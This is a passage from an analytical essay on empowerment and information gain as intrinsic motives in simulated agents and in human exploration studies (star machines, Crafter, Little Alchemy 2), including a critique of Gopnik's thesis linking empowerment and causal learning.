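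| Next step | Information gain about the food | Ambiguity saved |
|---|---|---|
| On the source where the agent already is | 0.722 | 1 |
| On a source after a long absence | 1 | 1 |
| On a source whose state the agent already knows for certain | 0 | 1 |
| Away from both sources | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the agent learns nothing and still gets the full saving because the preferences cover position and energy but not the readings. If the risk included the readings, with all of them equally preferred, the entropy of the coin flips would lower the risk away from the source. This would cancel the saving and leave only the information gain. For an agent already on a source, 0.722 of the 1.722 bits that favor staying are epistemic value in the sense of I(S;O|a). The other bit is a preference for clear readings, even when the agent learns nothing from them.

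The difference affects whether the agent prefers to stay alive. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote tried three penalties for death. Their preference of one in a million for zero energy implies a penalty of 1,382 nats, but they used 100 nats because the larger penalty made the agent nearly deterministic at low energy. With a penalty of zero, which was meant to make death as acceptable as any other state, agents with d up to about 2.5 ranked being nearly dead above being well fed. Ambiguity helps explain this, because every step away from the sources adds to an agent's expected free energy until it dies. Information gain would not have this effect, because a living agent's expected information gain is never negative, so it could not learn more by dying.

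For agents with high d, the penalty made almost no difference to how random their actions were at each energy level. Perhaps something other than an aversion to death keeps these agents at their source. Since their other preferences are flat, the cause would have to be the unpredictable energy level, the clear readings or both. This is the closest these simulations come to behavior that preferences don't explain. However, the comparison only measures how predictable the agents' actions were, so it doesn't show whether they stayed at the source. Even if they did, more of the pull would come from ambiguity than from information.

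### The missing control

No behavior in these simulations can be confidently attributed to information gain. Isolating its effect would require an active inference agent with beliefs, flat preferences that treat death like any other state, and an epistemic term that measures information gain instead of ambiguity. The four-rooms simulation with a uniform target nearly meets the condition on preferences, but its agent had nothing to find out. The hidden-food simulation with zero penalty for death also comes close, but it still uses the ambiguity term.

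Running this agent in the grid with two sources would still not be enough. Suppose it cares only about information and is standing on one source. It gains 5.78 bits about the food if it stays for eight steps, but only 1 bit, on the last step, if it spends them walking to the other source. It would therefore stay, just like an agent that cares only about its next meal.

The grid also needs a place that offers information without food, such as a lookout in the middle, four steps from each source, where both readings are accurate. Watching from there would yield 1.44 bits per step, twice as much as standing on a source. An agent driven by information gain would spend most of its time at the lookout and leave to eat only so that it could keep watching. An agent driven only by survival would go there when it needed to know which source to visit. An empowerment agent would have little reason to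 go there for the readings, because it already sees its own position and the readings would hardly help it tell its actions apart. Running the full active inference agent with and without its information-gain term would then show how much of its time at the lookout is due to epistemic value.

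## Children and adults in games and causal puzzles

In the grid worlds, researchers chose what each agent would maximize and then watched how it behaved. With people, researchers see the behavior and have to infer the motive, which is difficult because wanting control and wanting to learn often lead to the same action. Someone who presses an unfamiliar button may want to make something happen or to find out what the button does.

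People might also want *empowerment gain*, an increase in their influence rather than a high level of it. Keller and colleagues built a reward of this kind into an artificial agent. Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes that the same motive helps children learn what causes what.

### Three star machines

In *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines on a screen. Each machine had a large, a medium and a small slot, and a star dropped into any slot came out large, medium or small. The first machine made stars that matched the size of the slot. The second always made the same size, which was large for some participants and medium for others. The third made random sizes. Participants watched each machine make nine stars, three per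 slot, and could see all the results for the rest of the experiment.

Yiu and colleagues call the matching machine "controllable and variable", the constant machine "purely controllable" and the random machine "purely variable". But if the action is the choice of slot and the outcome is the size of the star, only the matching machine offers any empowerment (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits). The constant machine is predictable, but it offers zero empowerment because the choice of slot makes no difference to the outcome. The random machine also offers zero empowerment, though each new star from it gives 1.585 bits of state information.

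The machines differ much less in how much participants can still learn from them. If participants began with no idea how often each slot produces each size, one more star from any of the three machines would give them about 0.2 bits of information about how that machine works. The choice of machine therefore distinguishes a preference for control from a preference for randomness, but not from a wish to learn.

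Participants first had to make specific things: an extra small star (using a new slot added to every machine), then hats of three sizes, then bright and dim light bulbs. For the bulbs, they had to apply what they had learned about size to brightness.

| Task | Children correct | Adults correct | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small star | 46% | 81% | 33% |
| Hats of a given size | 56% | 87% | 22% on average |
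| Bright bulb, if the constant machine made large stars | 72% | 77% | 42% |
| Bright bulb, if it made medium stars | 58% | 70% | 8% |
| Dim bulb | 48% | 69% | 17% |

The children's result for the extra small star was the weakest, but it was still above chance (p = 0.017), so even the children had learned something general about how the machines worked. We can infer little from this about what they wanted, because anyone who has to make a small hat needs a machine that reliably makes small things.

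The last two questions came closer to testing motives. Participants chose which machine to keep if they had to "work to make new things", and which to keep if they could simply have more things to play with. The paper doesn't print all the percentages, but the missing ones follow from its test statistics. It also prints 66.7 percent as the share of adults who would keep the random machine for work, but the test statistic fits only 6.67 percent.

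| Machine | Children, work | Children, play | Adults, work | Adults, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 49% | 31% | 75% | 59% |
| Constant | 31% | 34% | 18% | 21% |
| Random | 20% | 35% | 7% | 20% |

The paper gives no effect sizes for the change from work to play, but its statistics are consistent with a McNemar test, which counts only people who changed their answer. If that is the test used, 21 children switched away from the matching machine when asked about play instead of work, and 7 switched to it, a ratio of 3 to 1. Among adults, 38 switched away from it and 19 switched to it.

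Children had no favorite machine for play, where we would expect a preference if they sought empowerment for its own sake. Yiu and colleagues noticed that children also used the random machine more than adults did in the making tasks, and suggest that this may be noise or a special sensitivity to information gain. The same two explanations could apply to the even split in play. Adults preferred the matching machine for play, which is some evidence that they like control even without an assigned goal, although they may have been thinking of things they would later want to make.

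A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used two machines. In one, the slot determined a star's size while its brightness varied at random, and in the other, the slot determined brightness while size varied at random. When choosing which machine to keep to "make bigger things", 73 percent of children and 80 percent of adults chose the one that controlled size. To "make brighter things", 71 percent of children and 88 percent of adults chose the one that controlled brightness.

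However, both machines have an empowerment of 1.585 bits and the same amount of randomness, so an agent maximizing either quantity would not prefer one machine over the other. The participants preferred one because the question named a feature. They had operated the machines themselves, but they had to put exactly three stars in each of the six slots, so their exploration couldn't show what motivated them either. The experiment shows that children can identify the feature they control even when another varies just as much, which is an important part of causal learning.

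### Two more machines

The star machines could separate the motives with two additions. One would be a covered machine that is equally likely to be a matching machine or a random one. The other would be a constant machine whose output participants haven't yet seen, so that it might make any of the three sizes. If participants are certain about the familiar machines, the figures for the next star, in bits, are these:

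| Machine | State information gain | Parameter information gain | Empowerment now | Expected empowerment gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |
| Random | 1.585 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant, size unknown | 1.585 | 1.585 | 0 | 0 |
| Covered | 1.252 | 0.459 | 0.333 | 0.179 |

Someone who wants control would choose the matching machine, while someone who wants to learn how machines work would choose the constant one, even though knowing the size of its stars gives no control over them. The covered machine is the best choice only for someone who wants to gain empowerment, since a star of the right size would be evidence that the slots matter. A preference for randomness would show up after the first star, when the constant machine is predictable and the random one still isn't. None of the human studies offered such a choice.

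### Progress in an open world

In *Crafter*, a game similar to Minecraft, players gather materials, build tools and try to stay alive. In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) let people play the game for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal or showing them a score. They analyzed data from 26 children aged eight or older and 24 adults. For comparison, they trained artificial agents for a million steps with a reward for novelty, for variety of states, or for the game's achievements and staying healthy. Another agent acted at random.

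Most of the study's measures of progress count achievements in Crafter, which mark the meaningful changes a player can make. Lidayan and colleagues compared these scores with three other quantities. *Entropy* was the variety of states a player had visited. *Empowerment* was the one-step channel capacity in each state, summed over all states. They computed it from the player's own past transitions with the Blahut–Arimoto procedure. *Information gain* depended only on N, the number of times the player had tried an action in a state. They counted a total of log(1 + N) for each state–action pair and averaged the increase over all transitions. A state consisted of what the player was facing, the inventory, and any rise in health, food or similar measures. They left movements out of the analysis.

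Among the human players, achievement scores correlated positively with entropy and empowerment, but not with information gain. The paper plots these correlations and reports them as significant at p < 0.05 but gives no coefficients, so we can't say how strong they were. Adults scored higher than all the artificial agents on all three quantities. They also scored higher than children on entropy and empowerment, but children matched them on information gain. During play, entropy rose quickly and then leveled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Information gain per episode fell as the easiest discoveries ran out, though it stayed higher in people than in the agents. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy may be the better guide early in exploration and empowerment the better guide later.

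Information gain performed poorly, but this is weak evidence about epistemic value because the measure ignores what the player observes. With logarithms to base 2, the first try of an action in a given state adds 1 bit, the second 0.585 and the third 0.415, whatever happens. As Lidayan and colleagues point out, a player can score well by pressing every button in front of every object, although most of these actions do nothing. A player with a good causal model would soon predict most of these failures and expect to learn little from more of them.

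The difference between the other two curves may also come partly from the formulas. As with the tabular agent on the ice, an untried action counts as equally likely to lead to any state, so a single try raises the estimate for a state from zero to 0.96 bits if there are 100 possible states, even if the action did nothing. Suppose a player keeps entering new states at a constant rate and tries one action in each:

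| States visited | Entropy in bits | Summed empowerment in bits, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1,000 |

Entropy levels off while empowerment keeps rising, even though the player's habits never change. The same arithmetic makes empowerment rise more steeply among players with high entropy, as Lidayan and colleagues found. The correlation with achievements is also partly built into the measures, because a player who makes a new tool has a new inventory and so enters new states.

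This estimate of empowerment increases both when players acquire a tool and when they learn what an action does, so it can't distinguish a desire for control from a desire to learn what they can control.

The children's remarks to themselves are more direct evidence of their motives. Among ten children who talked enough to analyze, those who expressed more goals unlocked more achievements per episode (ρ = 0.8, p = 0.005), whereas the share of remarks that were questions was unrelated to progress. This is only weak evidence that control mattered more than curiosity. Lidayan and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and the language model that sorted the remarks classified a player's plan to find out what happens after dying as a goal, although it was also a wish to learn.

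### Counting what an element can make

Players of *Little Alchemy 2* start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them in pairs to make up to 720 elements. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 4.7 million attempts by 29,493 players. The average player made 158 attempts and found 51 elements. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything, but many of these make sense, such as fire and earth making lava.

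Brändle and colleagues compared two explanations of which combinations people try. According to the first, people prefer elements they have rarely used. An element chosen t times in T trials gets an uncertainty bonus of

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t+1}}.$$

According to the second, people prefer combinations that lead to empowering elements, which can in turn make many others. "Human" can make 83 other elements, while "alien" can make only one. Since the game's rules aren't known in advance, Brändle and colleagues estimated players' intuitions with neural networks that used the meanings of the elements' names to predict which combinations would work and what they would produce. The value of a combination is its chance of success times the expected number of further elements the result could make.

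Brändle and colleagues then compared each combination a player tried with a random one that the player could have tried. Empowerment and uncertainty both helped to predict the choice, with regression coefficients of 0.38 and 0.22, so a one-unit increase multiplied the odds of choosing a combination by 1.46 for empowerment and 1.25 for uncertainty. The z-values, 369 and 204, are large mainly because there were millions of choices. In simulations, the researchers couldn't fully distinguish the uncertainty strategy from random exploration. A preference for recently used elements had a coefficient of 1.76, partly because the game leaves elements on the playing area after a failed combination, but including this preference did not weaken the effect of empowerment.

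A combination that fails can't be empowering, so some of this effect could be a preference for success. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with other failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. That analysis used the game's real rules instead of the networks' guesses, so 0.08 isn't directly comparable with the main result. In another analysis that controlled for predicted success, the coefficient was 0.12. People seem to care about what an element can make, but much less than the main result suggests.

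### How close is the count to a channel capacity?

A player who knows the rules and has every element can get 84 different results by combining "human" with any element, counting no new element as one result. This gives a capacity of log₂ 84 = 6.39 bits. "Alien" has two possible results, so its capacity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Capacity increases with the number of possible results, so both measures rank known elements in the same order.

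The expected number of uses and the expected capacity can rank combinations differently when the player is unsure what a combination will produce. Suppose one combination has a 10 percent chance of making an element with 83 uses and otherwise fails, while another is certain to make an element with 8 uses. The expected numbers of uses are 8.3 and 8, so the model ranks the gamble higher. The expected capacities are 0.64 and 3.17 bits, so an agent maximizing empowerment would choose the safe combination.

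The count also ignores what the player can already do. It includes combinations with elements the player doesn't have, and it gives "human" the same 83 points at every stage of the game. If the measure were capacity, 83 additional outcomes would add 0.87 bits for a player who can already produce 100, but only 0.22 bits for one who can produce 500. The count also doesn't maximize over a distribution of actions. So the study supports the idea that players prefer elements with many uses, which is close to the original idea of empowerment, but it doesn't test the formula.

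### The same rules without meanings

Brändle and colleagues also ran two smaller versions of the game with the same underlying rules. *Tiny Alchemy* kept the meaningful names and pictures, while *Tiny Pixels* replaced the names with nonsense words and scrambled the pictures.

| | Tiny Alchemy | Tiny Pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 97 | 98 |
| Average attempts | 466 | 159 |
| Average elements found | 89 | 28 |
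| Coefficient for empowerment | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient for uncertainty | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The differences in attempts and in elements found were both large, at about one standard deviation (Cohen's d of 1.02 and 1.03). Without meanings, players no longer favored empowering elements. This fits the distinction between subjective and objective empowerment, because the elements had the same uses in both games and only the players' ability to foresee those uses differed.

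Participants stopped playing sooner in Tiny Pixels, even though they had more to learn in that version. This isn't strong evidence against curiosity, because they earned ten cents for each new element and found far fewer of them in Tiny Pixels.

The main game does even less to distinguish the motives, because nothing in it is both learnable and uncontrollable. An element with many uses gives players both more things to make and more combinations to learn about. Brändle and colleagues removed repeated combinations from the data, so every attempt they analyzed could teach the player something. They acknowledge that their model leaves out learning about the game's structure, and Mantiuk and colleagues cite the study to support their criticism that work on empowerment often assumes a fixed world model. Modeling a desire for empowerment gain would require players' estimates to change as they play.

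### Gopnik's two-way thesis

In *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment*, Gopnik (2024) offers a reason why the motives are so hard to separate. She argues that learning an accurate causal model will "necessarily increase" an agent's empowerment, and that increasing empowerment will lead to a more accurate causal model, even if only an implicit one.

The argument starts from an *interventionist* view of causation, which she takes from the philosopher James Woodward and others. On this view, X causes Y if an intervention that changed X would also change Y, so causal relations are those one could use to bring about effects. Empowerment measures how well actions determine outcomes, so an agent that seeks empowerment should find causal relations, and an agent that knows them should be able to use them.

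Gopnik adds that empowerment can grow when a scientist adjusts a model to fit the world or when an engineer adjusts the world to fit a plan. The car's designer, for example, created a causal relation between the gas pedal and the car's acceleration that did not exist before the car was built.

Her evidence includes experiments from the 1970s in which Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's foot to a mobile above the crib. Babies as young as three months learned to kick to make the mobile move. They kept kicking even when they hardly looked at it, apart from brief glances to check that it still worked. Rovee-Collier concluded that control itself had become the reward. This experiment separates the motives better than the games do, because a baby that already knows what kicking does has little left to learn from it. In a more recent version, babies alternated between kicking and keeping still.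 Alternating increases the mutual information between action and outcome, but it is also a good way to test whether the kicks move the mobile.

### Does an accurate model always add control?

An accurate model can include truths about things the agent can't influence, such as the weather that the gauge shows. Some of these truths are causal. Someone who learns that the moon causes the tides still can't change them. The knowledge may help that person decide when to sail, but only if they have a boat and somewhere to go.

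Correcting a model also does not always raise subjective empowerment, because the convexity result from the T-maze holds only on average. If a large slot on the covered star machine produces a small star, the machine must be random, and subjective empowerment drops from 0.333 bits to zero even though the model is now right. "Necessarily" is therefore too strong, and *Towards Empowerment Gain Through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* makes a more cautious claim for artificial agents, that causal understanding *can* improve control and empowerment gain *can* help causal reasoning.

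### Does more control bring a more accurate model?

Changes to a device are a problem for the claim that an increase in empowerment brings a more accurate causal model. If an engineer makes a car's pedal more responsive, the driver may gain influence without understanding the engine any better. Gopnik could answer that the change made the driver's belief about the pedal true. But that works only if the driver already held the belief, and it makes no other part of the driver's model more accurate.

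People can also control something while misunderstanding how it works. Suppose someone believes that the matching star machine squeezes or stretches each star, when it actually swaps the star for one from a hidden bin. They can still produce any of the three sizes at will, so they have the full 1.585 bits of empowerment. Their mistake would affect their control only if a bin ran out.

Subjective empowerment doesn't require the person's model of their actions to be correct. Someone who believes that the large slot makes small stars and the small slot makes large ones also calculates 1.585 bits, but gets the wrong size when they want a large or small star. Capacity measures how distinct the believed effects are, so swapping two of them doesn't change it. To detect the error, an experimenter would have to ask the person to make a star of a particular size.

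The best evidence for this direction comes from two experiments with about 40 adults each. In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Dai and Gopnik (2025) calculated information gain, empowerment and entropy for participants' exploration and used all three to predict how well the participants learned. The effects below are odds ratios for an increase of one standard deviation, where 1 means no effect.

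| | Information gain | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden rule for combining elements: choice of test | 1.12 | 1.49 |
| Hidden rule for combining elements: accuracy | 0.94 (not significant) | 1.41 |
| Detector: choice of test | 1.36 | 1.56 |
| Detector: accuracy | 1.66 | 2.10 |

In the first experiment, participants combined elements to find a hidden rule. Of the three predictors, only empowerment predicted their answers to later questions about new combinations. But information gain was again measured as novelty based on counts, and adding all three predictors did not significantly improve the model (p = 0.084).

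The second experiment used a better measure, parameter information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the causal structure. Participants had to work out which features of an object set off a detector. The detector responded 80 percent of the time to an object with all the right features and 20 percent of the time to any other. Information gain and empowerment both predicted accuracy, and they were almost uncorrelated with each other, so neither was a proxy for the other. Each had a stronger effect on accuracy when the other was high.

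This comes closer than the three larger studies to separating control from learning, but participants were told to discover the rule and could earn a bonus for it, so we can't tell from their choices what they would have sought for its own sake. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. People who have partly worked out the detector can choose objects with more distinct results, so knowledge may have raised empowerment instead of the other way around. The star-machine experiments can't settle this, because everyone in them saw the same amount of evidence, regardless of how much they wanted control.

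### The interventionist reply

Gopnik anticipates the example of the moon. Saying that the moon causes the tides means that the tides would change if we could move the moon, and this intervention only has to be conceivable. By this argument, learning about the moon does reveal a relation of control, though nobody can use it.

The reply preserves the interventionist account of causation but changes the meaning of empowerment. The channel from the moon's position to the tides may have a large capacity, but this is not the empowerment of any agent on the beach, because no agent there can move the moon. If we count all conceivable interventions, the thesis becomes almost true by definition, because knowing a causal relation then amounts to knowing what someone with unlimited powers could do with it. Yiu and colleagues themselves note that ideal interventions differ from the actions of real agents.

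The reply works better for mistakes about mechanisms. If no intervention could distinguish squeezing a star from swapping it, an interventionist can say that the two models have the same causal content and that neither is mistaken. If emptying a bin would reveal the difference, the person with the wrong model can't yet predict what emptying it does, and learning to control the machine under a wider range of interventions would expose the error. Gopnik doubts that there is any causal structure independent of agents, which supports this reply because without such structure there is no further fact for the model to get wrong.

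However, the argument assumes an agent that can try every relevant intervention and knows which result follows from each. A child with three slots has to predict only three effects correctly. The thesis is therefore defensible only for the part of a causal model that describes the agent's own possible actions, and only as a claim about the ability to bring about a chosen outcome, not about higher capacity alone.

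One could instead change what counts as the outcome. Yiu and colleagues write that building a better causal model is by far the most effective way to gain empowerment, but that reinforcement learning doesn't usually treat the model as part of the state an agent can change. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) redefine empowerment as control over internal representations and score a possible addition to a model by how much it expands the agent's future capacity to model and plan. In their simulations, agents guided by this score recovered more of the world's structure and transferred more to new tasks, and removing the score eliminated these benefits. Under this definition, a higher score need not mean more influence over the world. Knowledge of the tides could empower someone who will never influence them, if it helped with later modeling.
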